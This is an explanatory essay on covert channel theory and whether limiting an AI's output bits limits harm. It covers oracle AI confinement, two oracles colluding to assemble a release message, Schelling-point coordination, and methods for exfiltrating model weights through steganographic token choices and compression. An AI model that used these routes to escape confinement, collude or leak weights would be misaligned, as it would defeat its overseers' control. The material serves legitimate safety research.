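# Where the covert channel analogy fails for restricting AI output

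## What a covert channel is, and how the idea reached AI safety

A covert channel is a way for a running program to pass information in violation of the computer's security policy, usually through a mechanism that wasn't built for communication. Computer scientists have studied these channels since the early 1970s. They rate them by speed, in bits per second, because they reason that a slow leak threatens a secret less than a fast one. Some AI safety researchers have adopted both the idea and the measure. They imagine a powerful AI that its makers do not trust, confined to a machine where it may only answer questions, and argue that it can do little damage if its answers are short enough. How much the earlier research supports this argument depends on what covert channel researchers assumed about a leak's sender and receiver.

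### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) introduced the idea of a covert channel. It describes a customer who wants to run someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The service's owner has no right to see that data. Designers already knew how to stop a program from opening files it wasn't authorized to read, but that doesn't help here, because the service must read the customer's data to do its job.

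The service may then do its work badly, leaving the customer with wrong outputs that can be used to demand compensation. Or it may leak the customer's data to the service's owner, which the customer generally won't notice. Lampson's confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak.

In the best-known example, a program leaks a customer's data through the bill for its work. The program's owner must get a copy of the bill, so the program can encode some of the data in the amount. Suppose the correct price is around forty dollars and nobody checks the cents. The program can set the cents to any of a hundred values, so each bill can carry log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits, enough to tell the owner which of a hundred salary bands the customer falls into. Lampson thought that strict rules about the form of bills could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that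 eliminating it would take much more drastic measures.

Some other routes on Lampson's list are cruder than the bill. The service can remember the data until its owner next calls it, write a file into the owner's directory, or send a message. Two others are subtler. The first relies on the fact that some systems stop a program from opening a file for writing while another program has it open for reading. If two programs can open the same file, one can set a bit by holding the file open for reading, and the other can read the bit by trying to open the file for writing. With three such files, one for the bit and two to signal "sent" and "received", the service can pass a steady stream of bits to a program running beside it. In the second, the service varies how heavily it uses the machine, and the other program measures how fast the machine runs.

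Lampson sorted these routes into three groups. Storage covers files and anything else that the service can write and an unconfined program can read. Legitimate channels are outputs that the service has to produce anyway. Covert channels are those "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. By this classification, the bill is a legitimate channel carrying an illegitimate message. The term "covert channel" was later used more broadly, and the difference matters when the program is an AI whose whole purpose is to produce output.

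The simplest remedy is total isolation, under which a confined program calls no other program, but Lampson dismissed this as quite impractical. A better rule, masking, lets the customer decide everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels, including the bill. Industrial purchasing already worked that way, with the vendor publishing its prices, the customer computing the charge, and the vendor free to refuse the order. For covert channels, the operating system must also enforce the customer's specification, for instance by slowing the program down or making pointless disk requests to disguise its activity. Enforcement can be very demanding. If the customer can accept some leakage, a less demanding option is to limit how much information the covert channels can carry.

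Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. That doubt makes the ceiling attractive because a ceiling lets designers tolerate channels that are impractical to close, although someone then has to measure those channels.

### Sender, receiver and capacity

A covert channel needs a sender and a cooperating receiver. One process (a running program) has to signal on purpose while another runs to pick the signal up. Loepere (1984), in *Covert Channel Analysis*, an internal bulletin for engineers of the Multics operating system, acknowledged that this would hardly happen by accident, but argued that the danger lies in deliberate design. Someone can write a Trojan horse, a useful program with hidden code that steals information from whoever runs it. An author with a low security clearance writes the program, and a user with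 a high clearance runs it. While doing its advertised job, the program also reads classified files and signals their contents to a second program, which the author runs. This second program is the cooperating receiver, written to get the secret by decoding the sender's signals.

The Trojan horse also explains why covert channels matter on some systems and not on others. Where users decide who may read their files, a Trojan horse doesn't need a covert channel, because it can use the user's own permissions to hand the files over. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, concluded that the concept does not apply to such systems. It applies only where a policy binds every program regardless of what the user wants, such as the military rule that nothing may flow from a secret level down to an unclassified one. Multics had a rule of this kind.

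A demonstration on Multics showed how little such a rule could do by itself. T. H. Van Vleck, who worked on the system, writes on the Multicians website that he was explaining Multics security to Bob Mullen, a colleague at Honeywell, around 1976 and remarked that timing channels were too slow, noisy and easily clogged to matter. A few days later, in the terminal room, Mullen showed him that anything typed into one process came out of another after a few seconds.

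The trick used page faults. Multics kept recently used blocks of data, called pages, in fast main memory and left the rest on disk. When a program asked for a page that was not in memory, this caused a page fault, and the program had to wait while the system fetched the page. Mullen's sender read some pages of a public library file and skipped others. The receiver then read the same pages and timed each one. A quick read meant that the page was already in memory, so the sender had probably just used it, and a slow read meant that the sender had skipped it. Each page could therefore carry one bit. The two processes ran on a large installation at MIT under average load, while other people's programs caused page faults of their own. The primitive code occasionally fell out of sync and the receiver typed an X in place of a letter, but the text was still readable. Neither process did anything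 forbidden, since both only read a public file and the receiver also checked a clock.

Van Vleck and Mullen never computed the bandwidth of their channel, so the demonstration gives no figure beyond "teletype speed". It did refute the argument from noise, though Mullen overstated the point when he said that noise was irrelevant to bandwidth. Noise slows a channel down, but a theorem of information theory that Claude Shannon published in 1948 shows that it cannot close the channel.

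Shannon showed that every noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably, whatever code the two ends use. If X is what the sender puts in and Y is what the receiver observes, the capacity per use is

C = max I(X; Y),

where I(X; Y), the mutual information, is the average number of bits that seeing Y tells the receiver about X, and the maximum runs over all the ways in which the sender could choose among its inputs. For a channel that carries a single 0 or 1 and flips it with probability p, this works out as

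C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

With no errors, C is one bit per use. If one signal in ten arrives wrong, C falls to about 0.53. If 49 in every 100 arrive wrong, the receiver does barely better than guessing, C is about 0.0003, and the sender needs about 3,500 signals to convey one bit reliably. At that error rate, a program that can signal a thousand times a second would still deliver about 25,000 reliable bits a day. Lampson made the same point about system load in 1973, when he noted that a suitable code gets the information through however small the effect on performance, as long as it is not zero.

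In the literature on covert channels, bandwidth is capacity per second: the capacity of one use multiplied by the number of uses the system allows in a second. Writers on AI use the word more loosely, to mean how much an AI may output. Because capacity is a maximum over all codes, it describes the best a sender and receiver could do if they had agreed on the ideal code beforehand. This is a sensible measure for a Trojan horse and its author, because the author could have built the code into the program.

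### How much leakage the Orange Book allowed

The US Department of Defense built these measurements into its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (TCSEC), known as the Orange Book, which first appeared in August 1983 and became a department standard in December 1985. Its chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* defines a covert channel as any communication channel that a process can exploit to transfer information in violation of the system's security policy. This definition depends on the policy, whereas Lampson's depended on what the designers intended the mechanism for. It covers storage channels, where one process writes something that another reads, and timing channels like Mullen's. A bill that encodes a salary band in the cents seems to fit it too.

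Under the chapter's thresholds, a bandwidth above 100 bits per second is high, and a secure system should have no such channel. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings. The system should also be able to audit (log for later inspection) the use of any channel that may exceed one bit in ten seconds. Loepere's bulletin describes how the Multics team meant to apply the scheme. Engineers had to remove or slow down any channel above 100 bits per second. They could instead audit a channel between 10 and 100, just document one between 1 and 10 in the administrator's manual, and ignore one below 1.

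Even at one bit per second, a covert channel can leak 86,400 bits a day. At eight bits per character, that is 10,800 characters, or roughly 1,800 words of English. A 128-bit encryption key would take a little over two minutes to leak. At the audit threshold of one bit every ten seconds, the channel can still leak 8,640 bits a day, which is a couple of paragraphs.

The upper limit, a hundred bits per second, was roughly the speed of many computer terminals, and it seemed wrong to call a system secure if it could leak as fast as a common device could print. The lower limit allowed for the many slow channels that were part of the basic design of any shared computer, since closing them would have degraded the machine for its honest users. Nobody derived either figure from the value of a particular secret, and an "acceptable" channel is fast enough to leak some secrets, such as a key. The thresholds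 make sense for engineers deciding which of many channels to fix first, on a machine that holds far more classified text than a slow channel could leak.

### From confined programs to confined AI

The idea of confining a dangerous machine and studying its output has its own history outside computer security. Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people could confine machines with greater than human ability and use their outputs safely. In 2008, Nick Bostrom proposed an AI that would only answer questions, now called an oracle AI. In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" singularity, in which people would keep the first superintelligent systems sealed off until they knew the systems were safe.

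*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011; later authors usually date it to 2012) combined this line of thought with Lampson's. It defines an "AI confinement problem" as the challenge of confining an AI so that it cannot exchange information with the outside world, through legitimate or covert channels, without authorisation from whoever is in charge of the confinement. The paper borrows Lampson's terms but applies them to a broader problem. Lampson's program could tell its caller anything and only had to be kept from passing information to its owner, whereas Yampolskiy asked for control over everything that leaves the box, no matter who receives it.

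A perfectly sealed box would meet that demand but be useless. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) builds a formal definition of a "contained machine" on Lampson's problem and on Yampolskiy's generalisation. It takes from Chalmers the observation that a machine cut off from all facts about the real world cannot help with any real problem. Lampson gave up on total isolation because of the same difficulty. Some output has to leave the box, and the oracle AI is one proposal for limiting it. Armstrong and Yampolskiy, in *Security solutions for intelligent and complex systems*, define oracle AIs as confined AIs that can only answer questions and do not act in the world.

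An oracle running on a computer still has traditional covert channels. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, mention an AI that adjusts its computation to draw a message in the building's power-usage graphs. Engineers can tackle such a leak much as the Multics team tackled page faults. The oracle's answer, however, is a legitimate channel in Lampson's sense, like the bill. Lampson's remedy for the bill does not carry over, because a questioner who could work out the answer in advance and dictate it would have no reason to ask. This leaves Lampson's easier remedy for a legitimate channel that has to stay open, which is to limit how much information can pass through it.

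Yampolskiy's proposal combined such a ceiling with a rule about what to ask. He argued that open-ended questions give the AI room to manipulate people, so operators should ask only "safe questions" with restricted answers. A safe question is one that a human could answer without the AI, given time. In his example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer and thinks them equally likely to succeed. Testing either would take about three years of hard work, so if the scientist tests the wrong one first, the cure arrives three years late. Asking the AI which to try first can save those years. The reply fits into a single bit, which makes it hard to hide anything else in it, and a group of experts could review each question before the AI receives it.

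The example restricts the AI's reply to a single bit. It also restricts the choice of question, which is meant to ensure that even the worst reply leaves people no worse off than bad luck could have. Yampolskiy believed the protocol was verifiably secure against leaks even if the AI knew every detail of it. For confinement as a whole, his more modest aim in the paper was to delay the possible harm from superintelligence while people got some benefit from it.

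Later work kept the ceiling on output but often stopped mentioning the rule about questions. Babcock and colleagues sort containment into light, medium and heavy, according to how much inconvenience researchers will tolerate. They class a small number of yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before output, as heavy. In a set of slides, Babcock calls the approach "information-theoretic containment" and reasons that a few bits of output leave no room for hidden messages or tricks. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes a related design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only select from a limited set of answers.

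The connection is now commonplace. A survey, *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), lists Lampson's confinement rules, including masking and enforcement, and then presents oracle AI as a proposal that researchers made by following them, though the actual history was less direct. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) echoes Lampson's title and extends his 1973 setting from programs that somebody specified to agents that learn and act strategically. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has cited the history of covert channels as encouragement that early work on AI safety might prove useful, since researchers studied covert channels successfully decades before anyone saw one used in earnest.

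AI safety researchers borrowed the vocabulary of covert channels along with a model that has five assumptions. Each assumption has a counterpart in an oracle AI.

1. Somebody planted the sender. A Trojan horse signals because its author wrote it to signal, in a code that the author picked. With an oracle, the sender is the AI itself, pursuing whatever aims its design and training have left it with.

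2. The receiver knows the code and wants the message. Mullen's second process knew which pages to time, and the owner of Lampson's service knows to look at the cents. The oracle's receiver is the person who put the question, together with anyone else who sees the answer.

3. There is a fixed secret. The customer's data or the classified file exists before the program runs, and the leak copies it out. The counterpart is whatever the AI might convey through its answers that the people in charge have not authorised.

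4. Harm grows with the number of bits that leak, which is what allowed the Orange Book to rank channels by speed. The corresponding count for an oracle is at most log₂ n bits for each answer from a list of n, so one bit for a yes or no and three for a choice among eight, added up over all the questions anyone asks.

5. The analyst, meaning the person or team who looks for channels and estimates what can pass through them, is able to describe the system. For Multics that meant the mechanisms of an operating system, which its own engineers knew from the inside. For an oracle it means the AI, the hardware, the permitted answers, and the people who read those answers and act on them.

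## The view that limiting an AI's bits limits the harm it can do

Most precautions against a dangerous AI depend on a guess about its abilities. A filter works only if its designers know what bad output looks like, and a human reviewer helps only if the AI can't fool the reviewer. A limit on the amount of output seems to need no such guess, because ten bits allow the same number of possible messages whether a simple script or a superintelligence chooses them. This is the idea's main attraction for people who expect AI to become far more capable than its makers and can't predict how.

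### A limit that holds for every sender

Capacity is a maximum over all codes, so a cleverer sender can get closer to it but can't exceed it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a data centre. If only ten gigabytes leave the building, a thief has stolen at most ten gigabytes of data, whatever the method.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, proved a version of this claim for a hacked server that runs a language model. They describe the theft of model weights as a game in which the server holds a secret of n random bits and sends one message. A guard inspects the message, and an accomplice outside tries to reconstruct the secret. The server and the accomplice can agree on any code beforehand.

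Suppose the guard lets through M different messages. The accomplice has one guess for each message and so can name at most M of the 2ⁿ possible secrets. The chance of success is therefore at most M/2ⁿ, however intelligent the sender or ingenious the code. If the guard permits 1,024 messages and the secret is a 128-bit key, the chance is at most 2¹⁰/2¹²⁸, or one in 2¹¹⁸.

The proof assumes that information can leave only through the message. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues assume there are no leaks through timing or power use, and they trust the guard's software and the logs it reads. The limit therefore covers every sender, but only on the channels where someone has applied it.

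MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) tries to extend the limit to channels that nobody meant to build. It imagines an international agreement on AI, with inspectors monitoring a data centre whose owner is a government that may have hidden transmitters inside the servers. The only firm assumption about such an attacker is that it obeys the laws of physics. One of those laws, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, gives the capacity of a noisy signal as

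C = B log₂ (1 + S/N),

where B is the width of the frequency band, S the power of the signal and N the power of the noise. To hold a radio band one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the inspectors have to make the noise more than a million times stronger than the hidden signal. They can do this with metal enclosures, which weaken the signal, and with jammers, which add noise.

Defences have to deal with many channels. Engineers have sent 17 million bits per second through six centimetres of steel as sound, and 100,000 bits per second through a concrete wall as radio waves from ordinary memory chips. MIRI proposes tolerating a few thousand bits per second, because that makes the defences much cheaper. They would cost under 1% as much as the computers, according to an estimate based on only three weeks of research. The Multics engineers made the same trade-off when they left their slowest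 channels open.

*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) applies this compromise to AI agents, models that send messages and use tools on someone's behalf. An agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message, so Metere aims for a low rate of leakage and measures what remains. Each destination has a budget of suspicious bits that refills at a fixed rate. A monitor counts messages against the budget and delays or blocks them once the budget runs out. The monitor also rewrites messages to destroy hidden codes, such as invisible characters or a pattern in the choice of synonyms.

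Metere tested the monitor against fifteen programs that hide data in text, images and sound. The monitor cut the measured leakage to zero on every channel except the average brightness of images, where some leakage had to remain. These are good results against known methods, but they are less general than a physical cap on a cable, which also covers methods nobody has thought of.

### What a short answer can select

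A limit on bits restricts what an AI can say as well as how much of a secret it can copy. A series of n yes/no answers distinguishes at most 2ⁿ possibilities. A good player of Twenty Questions can therefore find one object among about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), but with ten questions can find one among at most 1,024.

The argument for safety is that if dangerous messages are rare, a short list of messages is unlikely to include one. Suppose, for illustration, that one in every trillion possible messages would lead its reader to do something disastrous. An AI that can write anything may be able to find such a message. Now suppose the AI can only pick from a list of 1,024 messages, which people drew up without regard to which are dangerous. The chance that the list contains a dangerous message is at most 1,024 in a trillion, or about one in a billion. If it contains none, the AI can't send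 one, however clever it is.

Each extra bit doubles the list and so doubles this risk. At 20 bits the chance is about one in a million, but at 40 bits the list has a trillion entries and the calculation gives no protection. On this view, the number of bits is a natural measure of danger. But the view requires dangerous messages to be rare among the answers people would actually put on a list, and a list of plausible replies to an important question is not a random sample of all possible text.

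### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turned this reasoning into a design in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They start with an unrestricted oracle AI that faces a simple decision problem. After someone asks a question, the oracle chooses one output from the set {o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, e}. The ordinary outputs o₁ to oₙ end the episode and give the oracle whatever reward its answer earns. The output e also reaches the people outside, but it eventually leads to the oracle's release and brings the highest possible reward.

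An oracle that maximises its reward will choose e, whether e works by trickery, bribery or a chain of events that nobody would trace back to the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one such output exists and that the oracle can find it. They do so because nobody knows how powerful AI will become or how easily it could manipulate people, and a design that is safe in the worst case should be safe in milder ones. Although they assume the worst about escape, they simplify harm by assuming that every output other than e leads to an uneventful end.

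Their remedy is to restrict the oracle to a list of answers, L = {l₁, l₂, …, lₘ}, from which the designers have excluded e and anything else that might lead to release. The oracle would still prefer e, but it can't give that answer. In the most extreme version, it answers a single question with yes or no.

The designers can draw up L in two ways. They can inspect each answer, which is feasible for a short list. If they want an oracle that can express anything, they can instead estimate K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, and permit every message shorter than K. If K is six bits, there are 63 such messages, counting the empty one, and a person could read them all. If K is 30 bits, there are about a billion, and safety depends entirely on the estimate.

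A low-bandwidth oracle also needs a reason to answer well. If L is a list of companies and people want to know which share price will do best over the next week, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest the reward

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the rank that the chosen company turns out to have. The best performer earns 1 and the worst earns 0. With 500 companies on the list, the answer carries about nine bits.

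The same approach works for questions whose answers nobody can score directly. *Contest* (Armstrong, 2019), which offered prizes for good questions to put to an oracle, gives the example of choosing among a million research projects on AI safety. The oracle names one project, and the funders support it and another they pick at random. After a year, they reward the oracle if they judge that its project did better. Naming one project in a million takes about 20 bits, less than three letters of ordinary computer text, but gives the funders a great deal of guidance.

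Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the reward must end with each question, so that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could accept a low reward now in order to be released later, by giving a series of answers that are each safe alone but dangerous together.

Their example with two oracles shows how this happens. The designers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. They build two oracles and ask one for the first five bits and the other for the last five. Each oracle chooses from 32 messages that the designers consider safe. But the people reading the answers put the halves together and see one of 32 × 32 = 1,024 messages, none of which the designers have cleared at its full length. If one of those messages would get both oracles released, each oracle does better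 by supplying its half of that message than by answering correctly. The oracles wouldn't need to communicate if each could work out what the other would say.

The danger goes away if people can verify the first oracle's five bits, reward it and shut it down before they start the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into small parts that people can verify separately. They also prefer questions whose correct answers don't change when people hear them, since some predictions come true because people hear them. Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, avoids that problem by earning a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

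The rule about rewards removes some of the argument's original appeal, because a limit on bits was supposed to make assumptions about the sender unnecessary. A cap on the total number of bits would hold for an AI with any motives, but if K is six, people could ask only five yes/no questions before having to retire the machine. To keep asking, they would have to assume that the oracle cares only about its current answer.

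### Stealing a model

The older reasoning fits best when the secret to protect is the AI's own weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The weights are a fixed secret, and the outside thief who wants them knows the code used to send them. At 1,000 bits per second, ten times the speed that the Orange Book called high, a covert channel would leak a 128-bit key in an eighth of a second, but would take about 250 years to leak a terabyte of weights (8 × 10¹² bits).

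In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed protecting model weights by capping all uploads from a developer's servers. Most data that people want to secure, such as source code or the emails of dissidents, is small enough to leak in a moment, but weights are so large that a cap might prevent their theft and still let the developer serve its customers. Greenblatt gave about a 25% chance that such a cap could cheaply stop every thief who didn't physically break in, and about a 60% chance that serious work on it would provide a useful line of defence.

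In May 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had put preliminary limits of this kind in place, along with more than 100 other security controls. It expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had taken over much of its systems would find it very hard to steal a model's weights before anyone noticed.

The cap on a data centre's output has to be high enough to let it send customers their answers. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (Rinberg, 2026) roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model takes up about a terabyte. A cap just high enough to serve customers would therefore let a thief who had seized the whole link steal the model in a day. Compressing the text before it leaves allows a lower cap. By the paper's figures, compression with a language model would increase the time needed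 to steal the model from one day to about five, or to ten if the language model is tuned to the subject of the conversation. On mathematics and programming problems, having the AI shorten its own answers before they are compressed would increase it to about twenty days.

A second defence limits how much data can be hidden in a model's text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses random numbers to choose among the plausible next ones. A thief who has hacked the server can use those choices to encode the model's weights while the text still reads normally. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues have a trusted machine rerun a random sample of the responses with the same random numbers. An honest server's text should match the rerun except in a few places where tiny rounding differences between chips change which token is chosen. The thief can hide data only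 in those places, and each token carries at most log₂ of the number of alternatives the checker would accept, measured in bits. On a model with 30 billion weights, this left the thief less than 0.5% of the channel's capacity, so a theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days.

A patient thief may still escape notice by altering very few tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that adds up weak evidence over many responses while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%. On four models, the test needed a median of 6 to 14 responses to catch a thief who didn't know the random numbers. A thief was harder to catch if they knew the numbers and changed a token only where two candidates were almost tied. On one model, such a thief sent 0.03 bits per token through 250 responses without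 setting off the alarm.

At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, while a 128-bit key would take about 4,200, or a few pages of text. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also say that such rates may slow the theft of a whole model enough to matter but don't protect small secrets.

The size of the secret isn't fixed, because a thief can compress a model's weights before sending them out. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a thief can accept much cruder compression than a company that has to run the model every day, because the thief can repair the damage afterwards with more training. They compressed a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, from the usual 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 56.5%. They argue that thieves could shrink models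 by a factor of 16 to 100, though the upper end is based on signs that larger models compress better, not on a full test of a large model restored from so small a file.

They estimate the length of a theft in days as

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s),

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the number of bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of the output that can hide stolen data. Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, or 2.88 × 10¹³ bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, and can use a tenth of that output. This yields 4.8 billion bits a day, so the uncompressed model takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressed to one thirty-second of its size, it takes 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, the theft takes 118 days without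 compression and less than four with it.

Time matters because the defender has some chance of noticing the theft each day. If that chance is 0.1%, as Brown and colleagues assume, the text-only thief has about a 0.25% chance of getting the uncompressed model out unnoticed, and about an 83% chance with the compressed one.

These results weaken the defence but not the reasoning behind it, because the time a leak takes still depends on the file's size in bits and the link's speed in bits per second. MIRI calculates that a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to leak at 5,000 bits per second. If the thief could compress the model to 1.15 bits per parameter, that would fall to about six months. The defender can restore the original time by lowering the cap by the same factor, if the customers' traffic permits.

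### Does danger need length?

Applying this reasoning to what an AI says requires assuming that a message has to be long to be dangerous. An experiment by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues casts some doubt on this assumption. To protect a strong model's weights, they let it send out only yes/no answers, which makes it very similar to a low-bandwidth oracle. A weaker model outside drafts a solution to a problem, asks the strong model ten yes/no questions about it, and revises the draft. On a contest mathematics problem, the ten bits replace a full answer of about 18,000 bits.

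The experiment used Claude Haiku as the weak model and Claude Opus as the strong one, on problems that Opus could solve and Haiku could not. With Opus's ten answers, Haiku solved between 23% and 72% of these problems on the easier tests and between 7% and 38% on the harder ones. The 72% comes from a set of only twelve problems. Much of the improvement came from the questioning itself. On school arithmetic, Haiku solved 23% with Opus's answers and 19% when it answered its own questions, and on contest mathematics it did better answering its own. Opus also had the correct solution available when it answered. The ten bits from Opus therefore added less than the headline figures, though in geometry they raised the share solved from 28% to 37%.

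Limiting bits is a weak limit on harm because the effect of a message also depends on what the receiver already has. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues mention a scheme in which the weak model drafts N solutions and the strong one picks the best, which takes log₂ N bits. Yampolskiy's scientist, who already had two possible cures, needed only one bit to choose between them. A poisoner choosing between two poisons would also need only one bit. Rinberg does not claim to prevent this, and says that the compression schemes protect the weights but do not stop a user from asking for something dangerous.

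Supporters can reply that the people questioning an oracle are not poisoners. For well-meaning readers, the danger is that the AI persuades them to do something they would otherwise refuse to do, and it is reasonable to think that this usually takes more than a word. The safety of a low-bandwidth oracle then depends on knowing how much more. For stolen weights, the corresponding number is the size of the smallest file from which a thief could restore the model, which Brown and colleagues could investigate by compressing models and testing them. Armstrong and O'Rourke give no procedure for finding their number, K, and it is unclear whether anyone could estimate it for an AI cleverer than themselves. The five bits in their example are the longest message that the designers feel sure about. They concede that less confident designers may have to settle for a much shorter list than they would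 like.

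## The view that a limit on bits is not a limit on harm

Five years before Armstrong and O'Rourke described their low-bandwidth oracle, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, considered an oracle AI that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined". They thought this rule would slow down social engineering (talking people into giving up access or control) and attempts to hide messages in the answers. But it would not stop the AI from steering people through the content of those answers.

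A reply chosen from three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. At eight bits per character, a hundred-word message takes about 4,800 bits, so someone would have to ask the AI about 3,000 questions before it could send the whole message. Steering people's decisions can be much quicker. If engineers ask whether a reactor is safe to start, a single false "yes" can cause harm, and it looks the same as an honest one.

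The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In June 2026 Christian Schroeder de Witt, a researcher at the University of Oxford, reached a similar conclusion about leaks, starting from Lampson's confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* accepts the classic limits on how many bits can leak, but argues that a clever sender can use those few bits to reveal the most damaging fact in the file, so a tiny leak may do almost as much harm as a large one.

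### A bill that the customer can't check

Lampson's remedy for a bill that leaks data was to let the customer calculate the amount. Schroeder de Witt makes some ordinary assumptions that rule this out. The billing code is buried in an old proprietary program that would cost too much to rewrite, and the owner can't easily share it for legal reasons. The customer can tell whether a bill is roughly plausible but not whether it is exactly right. The only remaining limit on leakage is the number of bits each bill can carry multiplied by the number of bills.

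Next, Schroeder de Witt makes both the program and its owner strategic, so each can reason about what the other is likely to do. They don't need to agree on anything beforehand, because they know many of the same things about the world. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that people who can't communicate often make matching choices anyway, because one option stands out to all of them. Such an option is called a focal point or Schelling point. For example, two people who have to meet in Paris but haven't named a place may both go to the Eiffel Tower.

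To see how this helps the leakers, suppose the customer's file is 1,000 characters long, or 8,000 bits, and one of those bits records whether the customer has a serious illness. The program's owner also sells life insurance. If the owner learns about the illness, the customer loses $100,000, while each of the other bits would cost the customer one dollar, so that one bit accounts for most of the possible loss. The customer has narrowed the channel to a single bit, so the program can only make the number of cents odd or even.

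A program that leaked one of the 8,000 bits at random would cost the customer about $13.50 on average. A strategic program that also leaked only one bit would leak the one about the illness, costing the customer $100,000, which is 93% of the harm from leaking the whole file.

The program can infer that someone who sells life insurance would like to know about a serious illness. This settles which fact to report before the bill goes out, without using any bits, so the channel only has to carry the answer. Without any shared expectation, the program would first have to identify which of the 8,000 bits it was reporting, which takes 13 bits, far more than the channel allows.

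A program could infer a damaging fact that doesn't appear in the file. It could read years of payments, work out whether the customer is likely to default on a loan, and send only that conclusion. Schroeder de Witt also gives the examples of whether someone belongs to a protected category or meets a security-sensitive criterion. Many important decisions about people depend on a few facts like these.

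Game theorists already knew that a small signal could have large effects. In 1974, a year after Lampson's paper, Robert Aumann described how a mediator's private recommendations can coordinate players who would otherwise have many possible joint plans. Traffic lights similarly coordinate drivers with very little information, because the drivers already know the rules. Schroeder de Witt applies the idea to a case where the signal selects a plan that harms a third party, the customer.

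### From a limit on leakage to a limit on harm

One way to write the argument uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to send the value of a fact under the best possible code. If a channel can carry B bits in total, the worst harm it allows is roughly

D(B) = max harm(f), over facts f with H(f) ≤ B,

where H(f) is the entropy of f, and the maximum covers only facts that both parties would think of. If harm is spread evenly over a large file, D rises slowly as B rises, and halving the capacity roughly halves the harm. In the insurance example D is already close to its maximum at one bit, so cutting the channel from 1,000 bits to one gains the customer very little.

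Schroeder de Witt objects only to inferring from a limit on leakage that little harm can follow. To justify that inference, a security argument has to establish at least one of three things:

1. The sender is not strategic.
2. The sender and receiver share too little knowledge, and too few conventions, for a harmful fact to stand out to both of them.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

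When harm is spread over many bits, ordinary limits on capacity often satisfy the requirement about entropy. The theft of model weights is an example, because a few hundred bits of the weights would not be worth having, however cleverly the thief chose which to send first. Schroeder de Witt's argument therefore does not undermine the case for upload limits.

For a medical record, the same requirement is very strict. If one customer in a hundred has the illness, the entropy of that fact is

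−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99,

or about 0.08 bits. A program could report the health of a thousand customers in about 81 bits, although their files hold eight million. The rarer the illness, the fewer bits the report takes.

Even a capacity below the entropy may not protect the customer. Suppose that half of all customers have the illness, so the fact has an entropy of one bit, and that noise flips one signal in ten, which cuts the capacity to about half a bit. A single signal still leaves the owner 90% sure whether a customer is ill, which could easily be enough to refuse them insurance. This example supports the stricter standard that Schroeder de Witt sets elsewhere in the note, under which the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. For a strategic sender, that means removing the channel.

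The inference from leakage to harm requires a sender that is not strategic, so it was already unsafe in the classic model unless both the program and its author lacked a reason to be selective. Schroeder de Witt reasons that a program somebody specified is no more likely to pick out a credit score than an arbitrary fragment of the record. But the author of a Trojan horse has a reason to be selective, and can program it to look for the one field that matters or for an encryption key.

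Strategic agents still make the problem worse. An agent can read a file before deciding what would do the most damage, while whoever writes a Trojan horse has to guess in advance what the files will contain. A Trojan horse also has to be planted, but two agents might coordinate without anybody having arranged it. This flexibility is limited, because an agent that discovers something damaging that the owner would never think to ask about has to use bits to explain what it found.

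### How well AIs coordinate without talking

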